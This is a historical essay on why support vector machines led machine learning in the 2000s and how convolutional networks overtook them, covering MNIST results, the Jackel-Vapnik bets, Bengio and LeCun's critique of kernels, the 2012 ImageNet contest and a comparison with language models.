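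LeCun and three colleagues published a longer comparison in 1998. On a test set of 10,000 digits, they reported an error rate of 0.7% for a combination of LeNet4 networks and 0.8%, or ten more errors, for both a newer network called LeNet-5 and an improved SVM. All three had used distorted copies of the training digits, which teach a classifier that a slightly shifted or tilted 4 is still a 4.

The networks then pulled ahead, though not by much. The table gives the best results on MNIST that LeCun listed in his 2007 talk.

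| Training digits | SVM | Neural network without convolution | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1.40% | 0.95% | 0.60% |
| With shifted, tilted and stretched copies | 0.80% | 1.10% | 0.60% |
| With copies distorted as if made of rubber | not listed | 0.70% | 0.39% |

The 0.95% result came from a network that had first learned features from unlabeled images, as did the best convolutional results on the originals and on the rubbery copies. Without that step, the best network in the middle column misread 1.53% of the digits when trained on the originals, slightly more than the SVM. LeCun was not a neutral judge, and his list has no SVM trained on the rubbery copies, even though training on them helped the networks a lot. Still, convolutional networks come first wherever the table allows a comparison. LeCun says in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of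 AI* that they always held the best MNIST results and that this encouraged him while neural networks were out of favor.

These figures suggest that SVMs did not become the leading method by beating neural networks. SVMs beat ordinary networks in some tests, and in the mid-1990s they matched convolutional networks with much less design work. But on the department's own digits, the best neural networks were usually ahead of SVMs and never far behind.

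### The two bets

By 1995 Jackel's department knew that large neural networks worked, but nobody could explain why. With so many adjustable weights, a network should have memorized its training digits and failed on new ones. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained by back-propagation do well on large data sets, with clear conditions and limits on their errors. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, and added the condition that he would still win if he worked out the theory himself.

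Vapnik proposed the other bet. He predicted that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that sort, and Jackel bet against him.

| Proposed by | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackel | Theory will explain why big neural networks work | 2000 | No such theory | Vapnik |
| Vapnik | Nobody will use such networks | 2005 | Still in use | Jackel |

Vapnik's prediction failed by a wide margin. Bell Labs had been selling check readers based on convolutional networks since the mid-1990s, and LeCun told Piatetsky that one of these systems handled between a tenth and a fifth of American checks for a time in the late 1990s. Banks had no reason to replace a working system just because theorists couldn't explain it. *The ups and downs of backpropagation*, by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, lists credit card fraud detection as another practical use that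 continued.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of back-propagation, liked to show his students the document recording the bets. He thought both men were wrong. Jackel had expected a theory that didn't arrive, and Vapnik had expected the networks to disappear without one. Hinton thought the networks were held back by the practical limits of slow computers and small data sets.

Vapnik was less wrong about researchers than about users, and the bet would have been much closer if it had been about papers at the leading conferences. By the late 1990s, according to Hinton and colleagues, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on back-propagation. Even LeCun stopped working on neural networks for about five years from 1996, after the break-up of AT&T separated his group from the engineers who sold the check readers.

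LeCun told Mitchell that researchers had left neural networks because the theory was unsatisfactory, even though the networks performed well. He considers this a mistake in method, because people preferred something they could analyze to something that worked better. LeCun has an obvious interest in this version, and SVMs performed well enough on digits to justify switching regardless of theory. But the bets support part of his complaint. Vapnik was right that theory would not catch up by 2000, but people were still using neural networks in 2005.

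Jackel and Vapnik were about as well placed as anyone to make these predictions. They had the same data, knew the strengths of both methods firsthand, and were looking only five and ten years ahead. Neither bet was about which method would read digits more accurately, the question their department could measure best.

Vapnik kept his view of what made a good method. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports a discussion in which he acknowledged that deep learning had produced impressive practical results. He suggested that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not clever and always appears as brute force. He thought deep learning and big data both had a flavor of brute force.

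## Why support vector machines led machine learning in the 2000s, and the case against them

Support vector machines (SVMs) took over much of machine learning in the late 1990s and 2000s, although the best neural networks recognized digits at least as well. SVMs were popular largely because a researcher with a modest set of labeled examples could usually get a good classifier without much effort. In 2006 and 2007, when SVMs were near their peak popularity, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who still believed in neural networks, argued that despite this convenience SVMs would not lead to human-level AI, and gave reasons specific enough for others to check.

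### What researchers liked about SVMs

According to the popular explanation, as Hinton and colleagues summarize it, SVMs worked better than back-propagation, required less expertise, gave repeatable results and had "much fancier theory". The results were repeatable because every training run reaches the same single optimum, and the theory was mainly Vapnik's.

Training an SVM took much less expertise than training a neural network. A person using an SVM with the popular Gaussian kernel had to choose two numbers, the penalty C and the width of the kernel, and could try a grid of values. A person training a neural network had to choose the number and size of the layers, the starting weights and the size of the training steps, and a bad choice could ruin the result. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003),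 wrote that neural network research had slowed because people thought training required "arcane black magic". They disagreed, and set what they believed was a record on the MNIST digits with a deliberately simple network.

SVMs were particularly well suited to text. Thorsten Joachims argued in 1998 that a text classifier should keep thousands of words as features, because few of them are truly irrelevant. The wide gap an SVM leaves between classes lets it use that many features with fairly little risk of overfitting, so its users didn't have to pick a short list of words first.

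SVMs also did well when labeled examples were scarce, as LeCun conceded in *Deep Learning*, a talk from May 2008. In a popular test called Caltech-101, programs sorted pictures into about 100 categories after training on 30 labeled examples of each. The most common design applied fixed filters to the image and passed the results to a kernel classifier. LeCun called it the only design that could work with so few examples. A convolutional network trained only on the labeled pictures got 20% right, whereas a system with hand-designed filters and a simple linear classifier got 59%. Learning the filters from unlabeled images raised the convolutional network's score to 54%.

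### How large the lead was

Interest in neural networks fell as SVMs became popular in the mid-1990s, according to *Topic Space Trajectories* (2020), an analysis of machine learning papers. In *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited*, Glauner, Du and colleagues (2017) extracted key phrases from 53,526 abstracts published in leading journals and conferences between January 2007 and June 2016. "Support vector machine" ranked first and "neural network" second. The sources included three journals with "neural networks" in their names, so the selection hardly favored SVMs. Neural networks returned to favor in 2012, more than three years before the period ended, so the lead was probably larger before then.

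The researchers gave more weight to phrases from high-impact journals, removed irrelevant phrases by hand and merged related ones, so this ranking is not a plain count of papers. An abstract may also mention SVMs only as a benchmark for another method. *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing* (2026) suggests that this was their main role in language-processing papers between 2007 and 2014, as new deep learning methods appeared.

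The rise and fall of SVMs is easiest to see in computational linguistics. *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked which algorithms appear together in papers from the field's main conference. SVMs first appeared there in 2000, ranked first in 2004 and dropped sharply after 2015. AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, reported in 2016 that SVMs had been the method of choice for most visual classification until a few years earlier.

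SVMs led machine learning, but their lead was never as complete as the one neural networks have now. In 2019, MIT Technology Review analyzed the terms used in AI papers and found that researchers had tried a variety of methods after the turn to machine learning, including SVMs, Bayesian networks, and evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them.

### "Neural networks" in a title

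According to a much-repeated story about this period, putting "neural networks" in a paper's title made the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then NIPS, now NeurIPS) less likely to accept it. Simard and his co-authors, an early written source for the story, reported that the organizers had said in 2000 that the phrase was negatively correlated with acceptance, while support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods (approximations used in probabilistic models) were positively correlated.

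They wrote this three years later and gave no figures. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2000*, a list of the 152 accepted papers, allows a partial check. One accepted title contains "neural networks" and another "neural nets". Nine contain "support vector" or "SVMs", and 11 others mention kernels. These counts fit the claim, but the correlation also depends on the rejected papers, which are not on the list. If only three submitted papers had either neural phrase in the title, two of the three would have been accepted, a high rate for a selective conference.

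The correlation may well have been real, but it would not show that reviewers were prejudiced. Papers with the phrase in their titles might have been weaker on average, or authors with good results might have chosen more fashionable titles. The conference accepted neural network research that year. Hinton was an author of three accepted papers, none with "neural network" in its title. The conference also accepted *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* by Bengio and two colleagues, which described a neural network that predicts the next word, as today's language models do.

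Later versions of the story add little evidence. The vision researcher Jitendra Malik, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2017, called it an inside joke of the 1990s and 2000s and gave no source. People at the conference also treated statistics about accepted papers as entertainment. *NIPS 2010* (2010), an attendee's blog post, lists "elephant", "snowboards" and "paranormal" among the words correlated with acceptance that year. With thousands of words to test, some will correlate with acceptance by chance. The story is decent evidence that neural networks were out of fashion by 2000, but it only weakly supports the claim that good papers were being turned away.

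### What people expected of SVMs

The 1992 and 1995 papers that introduced SVMs were about sorting examples into classes and contained nothing like Lenat and Feigenbaum's timetable for human-level knowledge. Only a much wider search could establish that no leading SVM researcher ever hoped for general intelligence.

In this dispute, the closest thing to a claim that SVMs are all anyone needs comes from their critics. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) described an attitude they called "denial", in which people supposedly reasoned that an SVM with a standard kernel can approximate any function and that theory guarantees good results on new examples, so nothing else is needed. Bengio and LeCun did not name anyone who held this view.

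Bengio and LeCun attributed a more modest attitude, which they called "defeatism", to researchers who designed features or a kernel by hand for each task and then applied an SVM. They accepted that this often gave quick results, but objected that human-level AI would involve too many different tasks for people to design features for each one. Even if people could, someone would still have to combine the separate systems into one.

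### LeCun's list

LeCun had already made a blunter version of this case in *Towards Human-Level AI*, a set of slides from about 2006. He proposed aiming for the intelligence of a rat first, and wrote that most NIPS papers brought the field no closer to it. Under a "speculation alert", he then listed the kinds of methods that "won't take us there". SVMs fit several of these categories because they compared inputs with stored examples, were "shallow" (they had only one layer of learned weights), and used convex training. He called such methods useful, "just not for our purpose".

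LeCun argued that if intelligence came from convex training, the order in which people learned things would not matter, because they would always reach the same optimum. This argument is weak, since a machine might become intelligent without learning the way people do. The case against shallow methods was stronger, and he and Bengio developed it the following year.

LeCun showed less foresight in the rest of the list. He also ruled out fully probabilistic methods, because nobody could make the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to 1 when the inputs were complicated. Language models avoid this problem by predicting text one small piece at a time. In the same slides, he wrote that back-propagation alone could not handle more than a few layers, which later networks disproved.

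### Stored templates and fixed features

Bengio and LeCun's main target was the local kernel, which gives a high similarity only to examples that are close together. The Gaussian kernel is the standard one:

K(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / σ²)

It equals 1 when u and v are identical and falls toward zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. An SVM with this kernel classifies a new image mostly by its resemblance to nearby support vectors, so each support vector works like a template.

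A U and an O in the same position share more pixels than two copies of a U placed a few pixels apart, so an SVM needs templates for every position. The number of templates multiplies when several things vary at once. If two small shapes can each appear in any of 1,000 places, covering every combination takes a million templates. A network that detects each shape separately needs only 2,000 small detectors.

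Hinton and colleagues make the related objection that SVMs cannot adapt their features to the task. They call an SVM "a clever reincarnation" of the perceptron because training adjusts only a single layer of weights on fixed features.

They still recommended trying an SVM for data with fewer than about 100 dimensions, a lot of noise and a simple underlying pattern. For images or speech, where the difficulty is finding a good way to represent a complicated structure, they recommended using back-propagation to find one. They gave this advice in hindsight, whereas Bengio and LeCun published their argument while SVMs were still leading.

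### The parity bound

Bengio and LeCun illustrated the weakness of templates with parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. With two bits, this is the exclusive-or problem. A local kernel handles parity badly because changing any single bit reverses the answer, so every string's nearest neighbors all belong to the other class.

Three bits are enough to see how the templates add up. Suppose σ is set so that the kernel equals 0.1 for patterns that differ in one bit. It is then 0.01 for patterns that differ in two bits and 0.001 for three. One solution places a template on each of the four even patterns, 000, 011, 101 and 110, and subtracts 0.5:

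f(x) = K(000, x) + K(011, x) + K(101, x) + K(110, x) − 0.5

- For an even pattern such as 000, one template matches exactly and the other three differ in two bits, so f = 1 + 3 × 0.01 − 0.5 = 0.53.
- For an odd pattern such as 001, three templates differ in one bit and the fourth in all three, so f = 3 × 0.1 + 0.001 − 0.5 = −0.199.

The sign is right for all eight patterns. The theorem that Bengio and LeCun cite shows that three templates could not have done this, whatever their weights. In general, suppose a weighted sum of Gaussians plus a constant solves parity for d bits, and the Gaussians all have the same width and are centered on bit patterns. Then at least 2^(d−1) of them must have nonzero weights, and that many are enough.

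| Bits | Possible patterns | Templates needed | Exclusive-or steps needed in a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | 19 |

The last column shows why depth can help. A chain of steps can combine the first two bits, then combine the result with the third bit, and so on, adding one step for each extra bit. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel has to store half of all possible patterns, each of which must come from the training data. If some patterns are missing from that data, the SVM can do worse than guessing on them, because their nearest neighbors have the opposite label.

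A similar result applies to curved boundaries. If a straight line crosses the boundary between two classes 19 times, an SVM with a Gaussian kernel needs at least 10 templates to reproduce it, even if the boundary is a regular wave that a short formula could describe. Bengio and LeCun noted that a rough approximation might need far fewer if most examples lie well away from the boundary. They also stressed that the number of dimensions matters less than how often the answer changes. An SVM can do well with thousands of features if the pattern is smooth, which may help explain why SVMs succeeded with text.

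### Toys on cluttered backgrounds

MNIST's handwritten digits were an easy test for template matching, because the dataset's preparers had centered every digit and scaled it to the same size. Even so, the best SVM that Bengio and LeCun listed misclassified 0.67% of the digits, compared with 0.39% for the best convolutional network.

For a harder test, they used NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys in five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. Each toy appears from 162 viewpoints under six kinds of lighting. The programs trained on 25 of the toys and had to categorize the other 25. The images are gray, so color gave no clues.

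The easier version had 24,300 pairs of training images, each showing a toy in the center of a plain background. The harder version had 291,600 training pairs, in which the toys varied in position, size, angle and brightness, stood in front of clutter and were sometimes partly hidden by other objects. It also had a sixth category for images with no toy in the center, so random guessing would be wrong about 83% of the time.

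| Method | Error rate, plain background | Error rate, cluttered background |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with a Gaussian kernel, working from pixels | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 6.0% | 7.2% |
| SVM working from the network's learned features | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The clutter nearly quadrupled the SVM's error rate and barely affected the network's. Most of the pixels in a cluttered image belong to the background, so two images could match closely because of their backgrounds, whatever toys they showed. The SVM was also slower to train, and would have taken about seven and a half days on the cluttered images with a hypothetical one-gigahertz processor, compared with about four for the network. Classifying an image took 2.2 seconds with the SVM and 0.04 seconds with the network.

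Speed on large datasets mattered even more for the future. With most SVM training methods of the time, computation grew at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, so ten times the data required at least a hundred times the computation. Faster methods had begun to appear, but the number of support vectors still tended to grow with the data.

LeCun had helped create both NORB and the network, and the comparison favored the network. It was designed to detect the same shape anywhere in an image, while the SVM had to work from raw pixels. Most people who used SVMs for vision would have designed filters first, as in the successful systems on Caltech-101. NORB also had thousands of training images for each category, compared with Caltech-101's 30. The two tests suggest that learned features won with plenty of labeled data and hand-designed features won with little.

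For the last and most informative row of the table, the experimenters removed the network's final layer and trained an SVM on the features the remaining layers had learned. This combination did slightly better than the network alone, so finding a boundary with a wide gap was still a good idea. The SVM had struggled with raw pixels because of its features. Bengio and LeCun concluded that SVMs could still be useful in AI as the last stage of a deeper system.

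### Objections to the argument

The parity bound applies to Gaussian kernels but not to all kernels. If the two bit values are written as +1 and −1, parity is the product of all the bits, and a polynomial kernel of high enough degree includes that product. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that polynomial kernels are not local, but said most people preferred linear or local kernels because polynomials tend to give wildly wrong answers for inputs far from the training examples. A designer could also write a kernel that compares the parities of two patterns. It would need only a single template, but only because the designer had built the answer into the kernel.

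The bound also assumes that the Gaussians are centered on bit patterns, so it doesn't prove that a good system must have many layers. If training could move the Gaussians anywhere, d + 1 would be enough for d bits, or 21 instead of 524,288 for 20 bits. Such a system is a shallow neural network with adjustable features, and training it is generally no longer a convex problem. Parity therefore supports Hinton's objection to fixed features better than it supports the case for depth, which rested more on other results about logic circuits.

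The comparison also favors neural networks, because a network that can represent parity may still fail to learn it. Training usually improves a network through many small adjustments, but partial progress on parity barely reduces the error. A rule that correctly combines 19 of 20 bits and ignores the last one is right exactly half the time, no better than guessing. Bengio and LeCun's theorem covers how many templates an SVM needs, not whether a neural network could learn a better solution from examples. They anticipated the objection that parity was a toy problem and replied that similar limits might apply to smoother functions. The experiments with NORB are better evidence that such limits arise in practice.

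The most serious objection in 2007 was that nobody knew how to train deep networks reliably. Bengio and LeCun admitted that networks with many layers had generally done no better than those with one or two, and often worse. Convolutional networks were the main exception, and the two researchers could only guess why. They placed much of their hope in a method that Hinton and two colleagues had published in 2006. It trained a network one layer at a time on unlabeled data, then adjusted the whole network. The method had improved results on handwritten digits, but it was still new.

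Deep networks also lacked useful guarantees about their errors. In a December 2007 talk, LeCun complained that the NIPS community had "convexivitis" and treated convexity as a virtue even when it limited what a model could do. He admitted that the standard way to train neural networks had no good theoretical guarantees, but thought the evidence that it worked better was overwhelming. The evidence was that strong for the problems he cited, such as reading handwriting and recognizing toys. For most other tasks it did not exist yet, so a careful reader in 2007 could have accepted the case against SVMs and still doubted that deep networks would replace them.

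## The 2012 ImageNet contest and the return of neural networks

In 2007, the year Bengio and LeCun published their case against kernels, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li arrived at Princeton University and began planning a data set that would later test their argument. She was giving little thought to neural networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that she had already assembled Caltech-101, a data set of about 9,000 images, and now wanted one that covered every kind of object people commonly encounter. She called it ImageNet. In 2012 a neural network won a contest based on ImageNet by nearly ten percentage points, and within two years almost every team in the contest was using neural networks.

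### A thousand categories and five guesses

Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and used search engines to find matching pictures, which people then had to check. Li and a graduate student calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to check them all. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, did it in two years, with three workers checking each image. The finished collection had about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

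The annual contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), every team could train its program on the same 1.2 million labeled photographs. The program then had to classify new photographs, 100,000 in the later contests, whose labels the organizers kept secret. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the 1,000 categories as a skewed sample of ImageNet that includes more than 120 breeds of dog.

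Each photograph had only one label, even if it showed several objects. If a picture labeled "strawberry" also showed an apple, a program could not determine which fruit the organizers had chosen as the label. The organizers therefore let programs name up to five categories per image and counted the answer as correct if the label was among them. The top-five error rate is the share of test images for which none of the guesses matches the label. Random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5%.

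### Hand-designed features and a thousand SVMs

The winners of 2010 and 2011 both used SVMs, but most of the work happened before the SVM saw anything:

1. A hand-designed procedure measured many small patches of the image. A popular one, SIFT, divides a patch into blocks and counts the directions in which the brightness changes in each.
2. Another procedure combined the measurements into one very long list of numbers for the whole image.
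3. A separate linear SVM for each of the 1,000 categories gave that list a score, and the five highest scores became the program's guesses.

Only the last step learned from the labels. The 2010 winner came from NEC Laboratories and two universities. *Large-Scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011) reports that the team's system used hundreds of thousands of numbers per image and terabytes of training data. Computing the features took a day with hundreds of processes running in parallel. The system had an error rate of 28.2%, against 33.6% for the next team. Xerox's European research center won in 2011 with 25.8%.

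These SVMs used flat boundaries, without a kernel. Akata, Perronnin and colleagues explain that such long lists already serve the purpose of a kernel. Leaving it out also made training much faster, which mattered with over a million images.

Eleven teams entered in 2010 and only four in 2011. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for most algorithms.

### The Toronto network

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes a network that takes the colors of the pixels as input, with almost no preparation of the image. It has five convolutional layers, then three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. The last layer outputs a probability for each category. The design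 had changed little from a seven-layer network that LeCun described in 1998, but AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's network.

The team trained the network on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games that carry out many simple calculations at once. The network was too large for one GPU's memory, so each GPU held half of it, and the halves exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images.

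Even 1.2 million images were too few to train 60 million parameters without overfitting, so the team reduced it in two ways. First, they trained the network on random 224 × 224 pixel crops of each 256 × 256 image and on the crops' mirror images, which gave about 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every photograph. Second, they used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step, so that no unit can rely on particular others.

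AlexNet also used simpler units than most neural networks of the time. Each unit returned its total input if that was positive and zero otherwise, whereas the usual units applied an S-shaped curve. In a test on small images, a network with the simpler units reached the same training error six times faster than one with the usual units.

| Entry in 2012 | Top-five error rate |
|---|---|
| One Toronto network | 18.2% |
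| Average of five Toronto networks | 16.4% |
| The same five plus two trained on extra images | 15.3% |
| University of Tokyo (second place) | 26.2% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% |
| Xerox | 27.1% |

Toronto's 16.4% error rate is a fairer figure than the often-quoted 15.3%, because it comes from the same training images that the other teams used. The runner-up combined linear classifiers on hand-designed features, a design close to that of the earlier winners. The three teams behind Toronto were within a percentage point of one another, which suggests that their shared approach could not be improved much further on this task.

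The Toronto team did not put an SVM at the end of its network, partly for a practical reason. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) pointed out in their contest slides that probabilities from several networks can be averaged directly, while SVM scores first have to be put on a common scale.

### How vision researchers reacted

Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 at a computer vision conference in Florence. *La revanche des neurones* ("The revenge of the neurons"; Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) opens with an anonymous French vision researcher's account of the day. In this account, the field's leading figures object that the method won't work for other tasks, and are stunned that a network has made ten years of careful design worthless. They were used to explaining why each part of a system was there, and Krizhevsky had no such explanation. When Li asked LeCun whether the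 network was fundamentally different from his models of the 1980s, he was delighted to answer that it was exactly the same.

The speaker, who had taken part in the revival of neural networks, gave this account more than five years after the event. Some of it is plainly exaggerated, such as the remark that Krizhevsky looked about 17. But Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) confirm in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that people at the workshop debated the result vigorously, and that the main question was whether it would carry over to finding objects within a scene.

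The demand for explanations hurt neural network researchers. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, the Toronto team recalled that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun's group around this time. The stated reason was that the paper used neural networks and therefore gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is more direct evidence of prejudice than the stories about paper titles at NIPS, though it comes from LeCun's allies.

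Cardon and colleagues see the switch as a reversal in which rules or models, once supplied by people, became what the machine produces. This description fits the move away from both expert systems and hand-designed image features. They also argue that the change came from a long controversy in which researchers redefined their machines and goals, rather than from one scientific model proving more valid than another. The contest fits that second claim less well, because its organizers had no stake in neural networks, every team had the same images, and the margin was too large to be luck.

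### The contests of 2013 and 2014

| Year | Winner | Method | Top-five error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | SVMs on hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | SVMs on hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | Convolutional networks | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | Convolutional networks | 6.7% |

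Twenty-four teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. Former rivals such as Oxford's group switched too. Oxford had come third in 2012 with an error rate of 27.0%. It cut that to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014, when it came second using networks of up to 19 layers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives winning error rates of 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organizers retired the classification contest.

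The 2015 figure led to talk of "superhuman" vision because people supposedly get about 5% wrong, a number that comes mostly from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had an annotator practice on 500 images and then label 1,500 more, of which the annotator got 5.1% wrong. A second annotator, who practiced on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong. More than a third of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar species or breeds, such as dog breeds, so beating 5.1% depended a lot on telling these apart. About a quarter of the errors came from not thinking of the right category. Google's network had trouble with thin objects, filtered photos and drawings, which the first annotator rarely got wrong.

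The shift to neural networks created a new conformity. In The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, vision researchers complained that it had become hard to publish anything unrelated to neural networks and that AI courses often ignored older techniques.

### SVMs as the last stage of a network

SVMs remained in use in computer vision for a while. Girshick and colleagues built R-CNN, a system for finding and naming the objects in a scene, to answer the question from the Florence workshop. It picks about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain an object, runs each through a network much like AlexNet, and takes 4,096 learned features from near the network's end. A linear SVM for each category then uses those features to score the region.

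An older system chose regions the same way as R-CNN, but used hand-designed features and an SVM with a kernel. On a standard test, the older system scored 35.1% for average precision and R-CNN scored 50.2%. Average precision is higher when a system finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. Both systems used SVMs as the last step, so most of the improvement must have come from the features, as in the earlier experiments with toys.

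Researchers then tried removing the SVMs. When Girshick and colleagues used the network's own final layer instead, the score on another test fell from 54.2% to 50.9%. They suspected the SVMs did better because of the training examples chosen for them, which included difficult regions that looked like objects but weren't. *R-CNN minus R* (2015) reports a larger drop in a related system, from 59.7% to 38.1%. Dividing each category's probability by the probability of "background" brought the score back up to 58.4%.

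*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) trained nearly everything in one stage. The network's final layer did slightly better than SVMs, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. More importantly, training was nine times faster and no longer required saving hundreds of gigabytes of features for the SVMs. Some researchers kept adding an SVM. *Deep CNNs Meet Global Covariance Pooling* (2019) did so to match the procedure of earlier papers in its experiments on recognizing types of birds, aircraft and cars, and found that it made almost no difference. With good features, the choice of final classifier hardly affected accuracy, and researchers dropped the SVM mainly because it was an extra step.

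### Why it happened in 2012

Hinton and colleagues estimate that in the 1990s computers were thousands of times too slow for neural networks to work well, and labeled data sets were hundreds of times too small. The networks were also too small, and their starting weights were badly chosen.

The estimate for data is about right for the start of the 1990s. LeCun's first network at Bell Labs learned from some 7,000 digits, and AlexNet had about 170 times as many images. By the mid-1990s, 60,000 digits were available, which reduced the ratio to 20, although photographs are much harder to classify than digits. Understanding AI reports that the GPUs trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. Training took five or six days, and would have taken well over a year on an ordinary processor, even one from 2012.

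More data cannot be the whole explanation, because the SVM teams had the same 1.2 million images and gained much less from them. Later progress did not depend on more labeled images either. The winning error rate fell from 16.4% to 6.7% between 2012 and 2014, while the training set stayed the same. In the separate object detection contest, where the data did grow, Russakovsky and colleagues attributed only about 1 to 4 points of the 21-point gain to each addition of data.

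Others give more credit to better training methods. The Toronto team reported that each of several refinements lowered the error rate by about a percentage point or less, so none of them alone explains a single network's eight-point lead. They mattered more because they made a big network practical. If the simpler units were also six times faster on ImageNet, training without them would have taken a month. Without the random crops, overfitting would have forced the team to use a much smaller network.

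Bengio and LeCun were right that deep networks would outperform other methods at vision. They had placed much of their hope in layer-by-layer training on unlabeled data, but AlexNet used only plain back-propagation.

The third explanation centers on the decision to build ImageNet. The Toronto team called the data set "the essential missing ingredient", but its creation was far from inevitable. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far, and the conference where she presented ImageNet in 2009 gave her only a poster. GPUs had a similar history. In 2006, Nvidia released the software that opened them to general computing, with scientific users in mind, and the cost dismayed investors.

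Without ImageNet, computer vision would probably have switched to neural networks later, but they could have regained favor through other fields. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a neural network on Nvidia's chips to recognize speech, and it worked well enough to surprise him. Fast chips seem to have been the more general requirement, since both speech and vision needed them. ImageNet determined when vision researchers changed their minds and how publicly they did so.

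### What SVMs and kernels still do

SVMs are still a reasonable choice for small tables of data, such as a few hundred patients with a dozen measurements each. This fits Hinton's advice to try them on noisy data with few dimensions. Columns such as age and blood pressure are already meaningful features, so using a deep network to learn new ones adds little. An SVM can learn from such a table in seconds on an ordinary computer. Combinations of decision trees are also popular for these jobs.

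Kernels have also found a use in the theory of neural networks. Suppose training moves a network's weights w only slightly from their starting values w₀. The output for an input x is then approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f is a list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. The formula describes a linear model with the numbers in ∇f as its features, and these stay fixed during training. The corresponding kernel compares two inputs x and z by the dot product of their lists:

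K(x, z) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(z; w₀)

The approximation improves as the layers get wider, because more weights contribute to the output and each needs to change less. In the usual version of the theory, changing the output by 1 requires changing each weight in the last layer by about 1/√n, where n is the number of units feeding into that layer. With 10,000 units, that is about 0.01. In the limit of infinite width, training the network is equivalent to training a kernel method, which cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

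This helps explain why very large networks train so reliably, and it is part of the theory that Jackel had bet would exist by 2000. But the theory describes a network whose features never change. AlexNet won by learning its features, so the theory leaves out much of what made AlexNet better than the SVMs.

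## What the two cases share, where they differ, and how language models compare

Expert systems and SVMs have almost nothing in common as methods. Expert systems declined along with a market, while SVMs lost their lead in a public contest. But both relied on people to supply something by hand that the next approach learned from data, namely rules for expert systems and features for SVMs.

The table compares both methods with language models on that trait and eight others. The last column gives a verdict on whether language models share each trait.

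| Trait | Expert systems | SVMs | Language models in late 2026 | Shared by language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge or features | Experts and rule writers | A designer, who also picks the kernel | Training, on text that people wrote | Disputed |
| Cost of one more skill | Interviews and new rules | New labeled examples, often new features | Often just a written request | Mostly absent |
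| Effect of more computation and data | Very little | Gains, but training costs rise steeply | Steady gains so far | Absent so far |
| Breadth | One narrow domain | One classification task | Many kinds of work with text, code and mathematics | Absent |
| Sudden failures | Common outside the domain | Common on unfamiliar data | Scattered and hard to predict | Present |
| Theory | Weak | Strong | Weak, apart from some reliable regularities | Present for expert systems only |
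| Commercial use | An industry that shrank | A component of other products | A much larger industry | Present for expert systems only |
| Claims of generality | Rare, apart from Cyc | None prominent | Common | Mostly absent |
| Rival already at work | Statistical methods | Convolutional networks | Learning from experience, so far narrower | Disputed |

### Work that moved from people to training

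Dhar's history of AI can be read as showing people having less and less of the work to do. It sorts the approaches by where their knowledge comes from and how much preparation the input needs. Expert systems got their knowledge only from people and needed a lot of preparation. Machine learning also drew on databases, but someone still had to turn the raw input into features. Before a program could use an MRI scan, for example, a person had to describe it in terms such as "large spots on the liver". Deep learning worked from the scan itself, and Dhar rates the preparation needed by models trained on large parts of the internet as "minimal".

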